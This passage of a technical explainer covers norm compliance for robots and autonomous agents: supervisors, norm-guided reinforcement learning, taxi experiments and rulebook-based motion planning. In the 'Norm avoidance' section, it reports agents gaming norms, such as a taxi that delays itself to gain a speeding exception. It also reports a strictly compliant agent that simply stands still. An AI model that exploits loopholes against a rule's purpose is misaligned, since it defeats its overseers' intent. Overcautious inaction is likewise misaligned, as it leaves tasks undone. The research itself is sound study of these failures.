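If a robot can be in only a limited number of states, a designer can run the reasoner on all of them before release and store the answers. The robot then only has to look up the answer during operation. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states. With 40 actions in each, there are about 40 million verdicts, which fit into 5 megabytes. At 5 milliseconds each, computing them takes a little over two days on one processor. But 40 facts give about a trillion states, and the table becomes impractical unless the designer can group similar states.

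Stored verdicts can also depend on what could happen later. Neufeld and colleagues contrast their supervisor with shields, which are filters that a program computes from a model of the environment before the agent starts. The program first marks the states that break a norm. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state, so an agent that starts in an unmarked state always has an allowed action.

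A shield makes the agent more cautious. The ghosts in Pac-Man move at random, so a shield that guards against every possible movement may have to keep the agent away from the power pellets altogether, as the norm that cut its wins to 13.9% did. A shield's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the environment model, and the program has to recompute the shield when the norms change.

### Training the agent to comply

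An agent trained with the norms can learn a good policy that complies with them, rather than relying on a supervisor to block the action it ranks highest. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation.

The designer then has to choose the size of the penalty. In Pac-Man, a penalty of 100 would not stop the agent from eating ghosts worth 200 points, but a penalty of 300 normally would. However, winning the game adds 500 points and losing deducts 500, so eating a ghost that makes the difference between losing and winning is worth 1,200 points. Alcaraz warns that if rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty can guarantee compliance.

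Neufeld avoids this problem with norm-guided reinforcement learning, which keeps the two objectives separate. The agent learns one estimate of the total future reward from an action and another of the total future penalty for violations. During training, the supervisor only observes the agent and reports which of its actions broke a norm. To choose an action, the agent uses a lexicographic order that puts compliance first, taking the action with the highest expected reward among those with the lowest expected penalty.

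Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty then makes no difference. Suppose one policy leads to 2 violations on average and another to 3. They score −2 and −3 with a penalty of 1, and −100 and −150 with a penalty of 50, so the first policy scores higher either way. If the designer instead combines the two estimates in a weighted sum, the choice of weight matters. Some weight is always high enough to put compliance first, provided that there is a policy with the lowest possible penalty in every state.

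In a small version of the game with one ghost, Neufeld trained agents on 9,000 games and tested them on 1,000. The lexicographic and weighted methods produced identical results.

| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
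| Task and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With training alone, the agent still committed about one violation every seven games. The supervisor alone eliminated violations but made the agent much worse at the game. Using both gave the highest win rate and almost no violations. That agent ate only one ghost, by accident, when they collided just as the agent reached the power pellet.

In the full-sized maze, the lexicographic agent stood still at its starting point, where it could not break any norm. An agent can always keep a prohibition by doing nothing, so one that gives compliance strict priority may never act. The weighted agent played well but had trouble with a new permission to eat blue ghosts. Its description of the game counted nearby ghosts but did not record their colour, so it could not learn a norm that depended on colour. After Neufeld added colour to the description, the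 agent ate blue ghosts and mostly avoided orange ones.

If an agent ought to do *a*, and failing that ought to do *b*, the method also penalises it as much for doing *b* as for doing an unrelated action *c*. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses this flaw with a training method that minimises penalties for violations. Its case studies cover repair duties, exceptions and duties with time limits.

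### π-NoCCHIO

Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO extends norm-guided learning to norms whose exceptions are in dispute. During training, a judge checks the state each action led to. If the action went against a norm, the judge consults "avatars", programs that hold the arguments of different stakeholders (an idea taken from Jiminy). The judge reports a violation to the agent unless these arguments establish an exception.

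For example, a self-driving taxi stops on the road, which is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop briefly for passengers. The avatar for law enforcement replies that this exception does not apply when there is a parking space nearby. Since there is one, the taxi has broken the norm. After enough training, the taxi might have these estimates when it sees a customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
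|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h, over the limit | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the two actions that lead to a violation and drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

The arguments need evaluating only during training, so they don't slow the taxi's decisions on the road. Evaluation is also fast, averaging 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. The company can remove the avatars before release to keep the stakeholders' arguments confidential, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. But nothing then checks the taxi's decisions while it is driving.

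Alcaraz tested the system in four versions of a taxi world, a ten-by-ten grid with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger, and loses a point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one. It must not drive on the pavement, speed or stop on the road, with some exceptions. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop.

- In the basic version, the trained taxi committed no violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79. It lost two points because it knew the time only to the nearest five steps.
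- The second version charges nothing for time until the taxi has a passenger. The taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 points, again without a violation.
- In the third version, a simulated human sometimes cancelled the exceptions to the speed limit. The taxi learned to obey the limit whenever this happened.
- The fourth version offers a short cut over a piece of pavement. The taxi took the longer way by road.

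Alcaraz also tried letting the agent keep every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. With a margin of one violation, the taxi took the short cut. A small margin can also prevent the agent from rejecting a good action over a difference of 0.001 caused by slight errors in the estimates.

These tests used a small world with three norms, and Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching a single run. They show that an agent can learn norms with exceptions, but not how often it would break them in a larger, less predictable world.

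### Norm avoidance

In the second taxi world, the taxi waited until evening instead of going straight to its passenger, because a taxi that carries a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis may speed. It broke no norm, but the exception was meant for taxis that did not cause their own delay.

Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent keeps to the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by bringing about an exception in order to use it. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed to go out for walks. A person who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, was not avoiding the norm by walking it. A program that only checks whether an exception applies cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in why the exception arose.

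Roughly, Alcaraz accepts the use of an exception in two situations. In one, outside causes created the exception, and the agent cannot reach its goal while keeping to the norm. In the other, the agent itself created the exception while pursuing a different legitimate goal that it could not reach any other way.

The proposed remedy has the agent learn more estimates, including whether an action will lead to an exception and whether the agent will later act against the norm. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. Alcaraz compares three ways of using this information:

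- The basic version first minimises violations, then minimises uses of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward.
- The compliant version also prefers a route that keeps to the norm whenever one leads to the goal, even if the agent could use an exception that it did not cause.
- The opportunist version also lets the agent use an exception that it brought about while pursuing another goal.

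The test used six small cases covering the possible combinations of who caused the exception, whether a compliant route exists and whether there is a second goal. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case. The basic version was right in four, the compliant version in five and the opportunist version in all six.

In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The reward-maximising tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds, while all three versions leave on time. In another case, an obstacle blocks the road, so a car may drive on the pavement, but it can also take a longer way round. The basic version uses the pavement, and the other two take the detour.

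The case that separates the compliant from the opportunist version is open to dispute. A household gives some of its energy to its neighbours, and the resulting shortage entitles it to buy from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks it should be free to buy, because sharing was a goal in its own right. Someone who disagrees can use the compliant version, which by their judgement gets every case right.

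These cases have no randomness, and Alcaraz chose them to fit his definition of responsibility, so they test whether the remedy does what it was designed to do. In a larger world, an agent whose estimates are slightly wrong may count as responsible for an exception because one action seems to make the exception 0.1% more likely than another. The compliant and opportunist versions also need the designer to label the goals. If "pick up more passengers" is on the tram's list, waiting at the stop may become a legitimate reason for being late.

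### Choosing when to do the reasoning

The three approaches have different strengths. Each assumes that the machine labels its situation correctly.

| | Checking at run time | Computing verdicts beforehand | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | a run of the reasoner, occasionally slow | a lookup | no more than for any trained agent |
| Guarantee | no forbidden action while a permitted one is available | the same, in every state that the model covers | fewer violations on average, but none ruled out |
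| Foresight | only the next action, unless special norms add more | as far as the model of the environment reaches | whatever the agent has learned from experience |
| When a norm changes | applies from the next decision | compute the verdicts again | train again |

Training can prepare an agent for some changes to its norms. The taxi learned to respond when someone switched an exception off, because this had happened at random during its training. But Alcaraz notes that it could not follow an entirely new norm.

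Neufeld's results favour combining training with a run-time check, and the combination also makes the time budget easier to meet. The hospital robot can check its 40 actions in order of preference. If it has learned the norms, its first choice will usually comply, so the check will usually take 5 milliseconds instead of 200. The robot will then need the cutoff and the fallback only in unusual situations.

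The combination also makes it easier to introduce a new norm, because the supervisor can enforce it at once while the designers retrain the robot. Until they finish, the robot may perform badly, like the agent that won only 46.6% of its games when a supervisor enforced a norm it had never learned. In a hospital, it may be better to take the robot off some of its tasks during retraining.

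## Ranked rules in motion planning

The hospital robot chose from 40 actions, each of which either complied with the norms or did not, but a car can follow infinitely many paths and can break a rule slightly or badly. Drifting 10 centimetres over a lane line for a second is less serious than driving on the wrong side for a minute, and a motion planner, the program that chooses the car's path, needs to account for the difference. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this that was used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

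### Degrees of violation

A rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives each trajectory x a number r(x). The number is 0 if the trajectory complies with the rule, and larger for more severe violations. A trajectory includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road, so a rule can measure collisions.

The choice of scoring function matters most when the car has to break the rule. Censi and colleagues compare three functions for a speed limit of 45 km/h. If the score is 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, slowing down after exceeding it does not lower the score. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car will keep that time short. If the score is that time multiplied by the excess speed, exceeding the limit by less also lowers the score. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so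 that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

Sileno and Zurek treat norms as constraints and values as objectives, but a rulebook represents both as ranked rules, usually with comfort and travel time near the bottom. Because a rulebook excludes no trajectories, the planner can always choose the least bad one. However, a basic rulebook has no threshold for rejecting even the best trajectory as unacceptable.

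### Weights and ranks

Many planners multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a car can follow one of two trajectories. The designer gives the rule against harm a weight of 10 and the other two rules a weight of 1 each.

| Trajectory | Harm | Lane violation | Delay | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B has the better weighted total, although it harms someone slightly to avoid a lane violation and a delay. A rulebook instead ranks the rules with a preorder, a transitive ranking in which one rule can be higher than another, tied with it or incomparable to it.

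Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. Formally, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). Trajectory x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

When harm is ranked first, A is strictly better than B because it is better on harm, even though it is worse on lane violation and delay.

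The designer could get the same choice by raising the weight of harm above 30. But if B's harm were 0.001, the weight would have to exceed 3,000, and no finite weight is high enough for every possible amount of harm. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites the stronger result that no single real-valued score can reproduce the lexicographic order of two or more criteria that can take any real value. A large enough weight exists for any finite list of trajectories, but to set it the designer needs to know the smallest difference in harm that the planner will ever have to compare.

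When every rule has its own rank, the rulebook gives a lexicographic order, which earlier work on minimum-violation planning also used. A planner can then optimise one rule at a time, from the top down. However, Penlington and colleagues point out that many solvers improve a trajectory by small steps, so a solver that considers only harm at first may get stuck at a poor solution that the lower rules would have helped it avoid.

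Their algorithm starts with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower-ranked ones at different rates. For any two trajectories, the sum eventually orders them as the ranking does. They prove that the algorithm approaches points where, to a first approximation, no small change reduces the violation of the top rule. Optimising one rule at a time has the same guarantee, but the new algorithm did better in a driving case study.

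### More than one best trajectory

Now suppose that harm still ranks first, but the designer leaves lane violation and delay incomparable. The car has two more options.

| Trajectory | Harm | Lane violation | Delay | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | no, A is strictly better |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| D | 0 | 2 | 3 | no, A is strictly better |

In work on rulebooks, a trajectory is "optimal" if no other trajectory is strictly better. Parent calls such a trajectory maximal. A and C are equal on harm, the only rule ranked above lane violation and delay. A is worse than C on lane violation, and C is worse than A on delay, so neither is at least as good as the other and both are optimal.

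If the two lower rules were tied instead, A and C would still both be optimal, but a designer may then merge the tied rules into a single score. Adding the two violations gives 3 for A and 4 for C, so the car would choose A. Weights are therefore still useful within a rank, where trade-offs are acceptable.

### A regulator's ranking and a manufacturer's

Because a ranking can be incomplete, different people can fill in different parts of it. Censi and colleagues think that rules and priorities about safety and liability belong in national or global regulation after public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. Manufacturers could then decide the rest. The paper proves that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference in the original rulebook:

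- ranking one rule above another where the original left the order open
- merging tied rules into one, for example with a weighted sum
- adding a new rule below all the others

In one test, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When keeping a safe distance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle. Either order would satisfy a regulator who required only that getting past the obstacle rank above both rules.

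The guarantee does not cover rules added in the middle of the ranking. If a legislator adds a rule against scaring farm animals and ranks it above the rule on delay, a trajectory that was preferred because it was faster may no longer be preferred.

Another test shows why the regulator must also define what each rule measures. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the planner minimised the speed of any collision, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit the vehicle there. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that were the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others caused. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

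Under the second rulebook, the vehicle accepts a faster collision to avoid being at fault. A manufacturer could not make this change and keep the guarantee if the regulator's rulebook had a single rule against all collisions, because splitting a rule is not one of the three permitted changes.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

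### Finding the best plans

Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli developed the method further in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, published in February 2026. The paper shows that rulebooks can express logical rules, optimisation goals and constraints in one framework. Its algorithms look for all the optimal plans, so investigators can ask after a crash whether the robot's choice was among them. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* describes the main results.

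The paper also proves that designers can turn any rulebook into a complete ranking without contradicting any of its preferences. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on this result, because a plan that is optimal under the complete ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook. A planner that needs only one optimal plan can therefore settle, in any consistent way, the comparisons the rulebook leaves open, and doesn't have to compute every optimal plan.

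Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that the algorithms generated plans efficiently in tests and outperformed standard methods in cases where those methods fail. Large problems are harder because the number of optimal paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map. In *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026) therefore look for a smaller set of paths that represents all the optimal ones within a chosen tolerance.

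The RA*pex algorithm extends paths from the start one road segment at a time and adds up the violations of each rule. When several paths reach the same junction with similar totals, it can keep one as a representative, along with the group's lowest total for each rule. It discards a partial path if another path to the same junction is at least as good, or if a complete path it has already found can replace any complete path the partial one could lead to.

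With a tolerance of 10%, one path can stand in for another if it is at most 10% worse on every rule. It may be much worse on a rule if its score on some higher rule is less than 1.1 times the other path's score. This second condition is very weak. Suppose one path scores 1 on both of two ranked rules, and another scores 1.05 on the higher rule and 1,000 on the lower. The second path is worse on both, but it can stand in for the first because 1.05 is less than 1.1. This can't happen when the first path scores 0 on the top rule, because 10% of 0 is 0. Any stand-in must then also score 0 on the top rule, and its scores on lower rules still count.

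Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues considered a stricter definition that requires a real improvement on the higher rule, but rejected it because it would invalidate the proof that the search can safely discard paths. They also state that the paths the search returns need not themselves be close to optimal.

The tests ran on a laptop with a five-minute limit per problem. The road map had 321,270 junctions and 794,830 road segments.

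| Test | Earlier algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest random graphs, 3 rules, no tolerance | more than 100 times slower than the new one | finished |
| Road map, 4 rules, no tolerance | never finished | finished all but the three largest problems |
| Random graphs, 4 rules, 1% tolerance | finished, and every path was optimal | up to 16 times faster, but paths need not be optimal |

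The earlier algorithm is the exact one from February 2026 in the first two rows and an extension that allows a tolerance in the last row. In the last test, both algorithms returned a similar number of paths. The researchers compared the number of paths, not how badly the paths broke the rules, so it is unclear how much quality the faster search loses.

On the road map, the new algorithm took under 5 seconds for problems that required exploring up to 100,000 partial paths, and about a minute for up to a million. These times might be acceptable for choosing a route, but they are too long for avoiding an imminent collision.

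### Small risks at the top of the ranking

Under a strict ranking, a tiny risk can leave a car stuck, like Bench-Capon and Modgil's car behind the obstacle. If B's harm score of 0.1 is an average over possible outcomes, even a one-in-a-million chance of injury would put B's score above 0, and A would rank higher however long the delay. Almost any movement near people carries some risk, so a car could brake for everyone on the pavement.

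Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, responds by giving each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The score of a trajectory becomes

max(ρ − γ, 0)

so all risks up to the threshold count as 0, and lower rules can decide between the trajectories. The designer can choose a different risk measure for each rule:

- the expected value
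- the worst case
- the value at risk, which is the level that the violation stays at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%
- the conditional value at risk, which is roughly the average violation in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 0.1%

In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Someone might step into the road, and slowing down makes this more likely because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is giving way.

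| What the car does | Chance of a collision | Impact speed, squared | Metres out of lane | Obstruction of traffic | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brakes hard and stops | 0 | none | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keeps its speed, moves over | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. The last two rules rank below both and are incomparable to each other. With a threshold of 0 for lane keeping, the best choice depends on how the designer measures collision risk.

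| Measure of collision risk | Threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | brake hard and stop |
| Expected value | 0.5 | keep speed and lane |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 0 | keep speed and lane |
| Worst case | 200 | brake gently |

The first row shows the original difficulty, since the car makes an emergency stop to avoid a 0.1% chance of a collision. The last row is also troubling because the worst case considers only the impact and ignores probability, even though gentle braking is ten times as likely to cause a collision as keeping the same speed. If the lane threshold were 1 metre or more, moving over would be the best choice in both rows. Moving over looks harmless partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn says the example was prompted by a crash in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto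 the road.

Thresholds do not fully remove the difficulty. If the threshold for expected harm is 0.09, trajectory B exceeds it by 0.01, and no reduction in delay can compensate. If the threshold is 0.1, B's harm counts as 0 and B ranks first.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. If a car accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision each time it passes a group of pedestrians, and the risks are independent, it has about a 63% chance of at least one collision after passing 1,000 groups. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total risk over a period of driving as well as the risk of each manoeuvre.

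### Planning in 50 milliseconds

The pedestrian example has only four trajectories to compare. For continuous choices, Wongpiromsarn developed an algorithm that can stop at any time and report a bound on how far its answer is from the best possible. A policy, such as a planned path, is a point in a space of adjustable numbers. The algorithm processes one rule at a time:

1. It divides the space into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each.
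2. From a limit on how fast the risk can change between nearby policies, it calculates the lowest and highest risk possible in each box.
3. It discards boxes that cannot contain a policy as good as the best one found so far.
4. It splits the widest remaining box in two and repeats the process until time runs out or it has settled every box.
5. It keeps the policies that are good enough on this rule and moves on to the next rule.

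When a policy meets a rule's threshold, the algorithm stops minimizing that rule's risk and only needs to identify the policies that meet the threshold.

One test simulated a car merging between two others on a highway, with eight numbers describing its path. Avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by not forcing the car behind to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The initial path made the car behind brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold. The algorithm removed this excess within 0.66 milliseconds and reached its final path within 22 milliseconds. It ran for 50.3 milliseconds on average, slightly over its time limit of 50 milliseconds.

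These times leave out the roughly 370 risk evaluations in each run, which simulated how the other drivers would react. At 1 millisecond each, they would add 370 milliseconds, far too long for a car that plans every 50 milliseconds. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulation, but its errors would affect every comparison. The bounds also require a correct limit on how fast risks change. In the highway test, Wongpiromsarn estimated that limit from samples and added a safety margin, so the bounds hold only if the margin was large enough.

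### Adding up degrees of compliance

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, also turn norms into numbers, but they use weights instead of ranks. Each norm has a function φ that is negative when an action violates the norm and 0 or higher when it complies. The total deviation Ψ is

Ψ = α₁ · max(0, −φ₁) + α₂ · max(0, −φ₂) + …

where the α's are the weights of the norms. Because the deviations are added, a small violation of an important norm can be better than larger violations of minor ones. With weights of 10, 1 and 1, trajectory B would again beat A.

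A filter between the controller and the motors takes the proposed action u₀ and replaces it with the action u that minimises

(u − u₀)² + η · Ψ(u)

The number η sets how strongly the filter corrects the controller. Batzorig and colleagues say the filter changes the action only as much as necessary to make it acceptable, but the formula does not guarantee an acceptable result. Suppose the controller proposes 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and the norm has a weight of 1. With η = 10, the filter chooses 55 km/h, because slowing down further would increase the penalty for changing the action by more than it would reduce the penalty for speeding. Bringing the car down to the limit requires η = 20, or η = 40 if the controller proposes 70 km/h. Fixed penalties in reinforcement learning also fail to guarantee compliance.

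Standard solvers can handle the formula quickly, and the filter works with any controller. It also keeps a running total of deviations, which the paper calls "mechanical guilt". This total can reveal many small breaches that would each seem harmless. For groups of machines, further terms measure the deviations that arise from their interaction.

### What a number leaves out

Batzorig and colleagues call their method a "quantitative companion" to deontic reasoning. The method needs that reasoning alongside it because a degree of violation does not represent everything in a norm.

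The score does not distinguish explicit, or strong, permission from weak permission. Suppose a police officer waves a car across a solid line. A designer can write this exception into the lane rule, so that crossing scores 0, but the car would also score 0 for something that no rule mentions. A score of 0 also cannot block a prohibition that someone adds later, whereas a strong permission in defeasible deontic logic can.

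Scores also leave out the facts that justify a decision. In Horty's account, an approaching ambulance is itself the reason to pull over, whereas in a rulebook it affects a score, and the planner compares only the scores. If two harms transfer the same energy, they get the same score, even if one is a means to the car's goal and the other is merely a foreseen side effect.

A rulebook still provides a fuller explanation than a weighted total does. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another trajectory does better than the optimal one on some rule, the optimal one does better on a rule that is not lower in rank. The car can therefore log that it crossed the line because staying in the lane carried a higher risk of a collision. But the reason the collision rule ranks higher is available only if someone has recorded it separately.

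Handling duties of repair, or contrary-to-duty obligations, requires a record of what has happened. Suppose a driver who hits something must stop. A designer can add a rule, ranked below harm, that scores 1 if the car has a collision and drives on, and 0 otherwise. This correctly makes stopping after a collision better than driving away. But once the collision is in the past, a planner that scores only future movements gives driving away a 0, because none of those movements includes the collision. The designer has to store the collision as a fact and include it in every later calculation.

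A score can also fail to distinguish a repaired breach from full compliance. If a rule measures how much of an invoice is still unpaid, a customer who pays late with interest scores 0, the same as one who paid on time. In Governatori's privacy act, that difference determines whether the company has committed a second violation.

Designers can keep some of this information by combining the two methods. Censi and colleagues mention that deontic logic could define the rules in a rulebook. A reasoner could work out which prohibitions and repair duties are in force, and the planner could then measure violations of only those. When the officer waves the car across the line, the reasoner would withdraw the prohibition and log the permission. The reasoner would have to run again whenever such facts change, leaving less time for planning.
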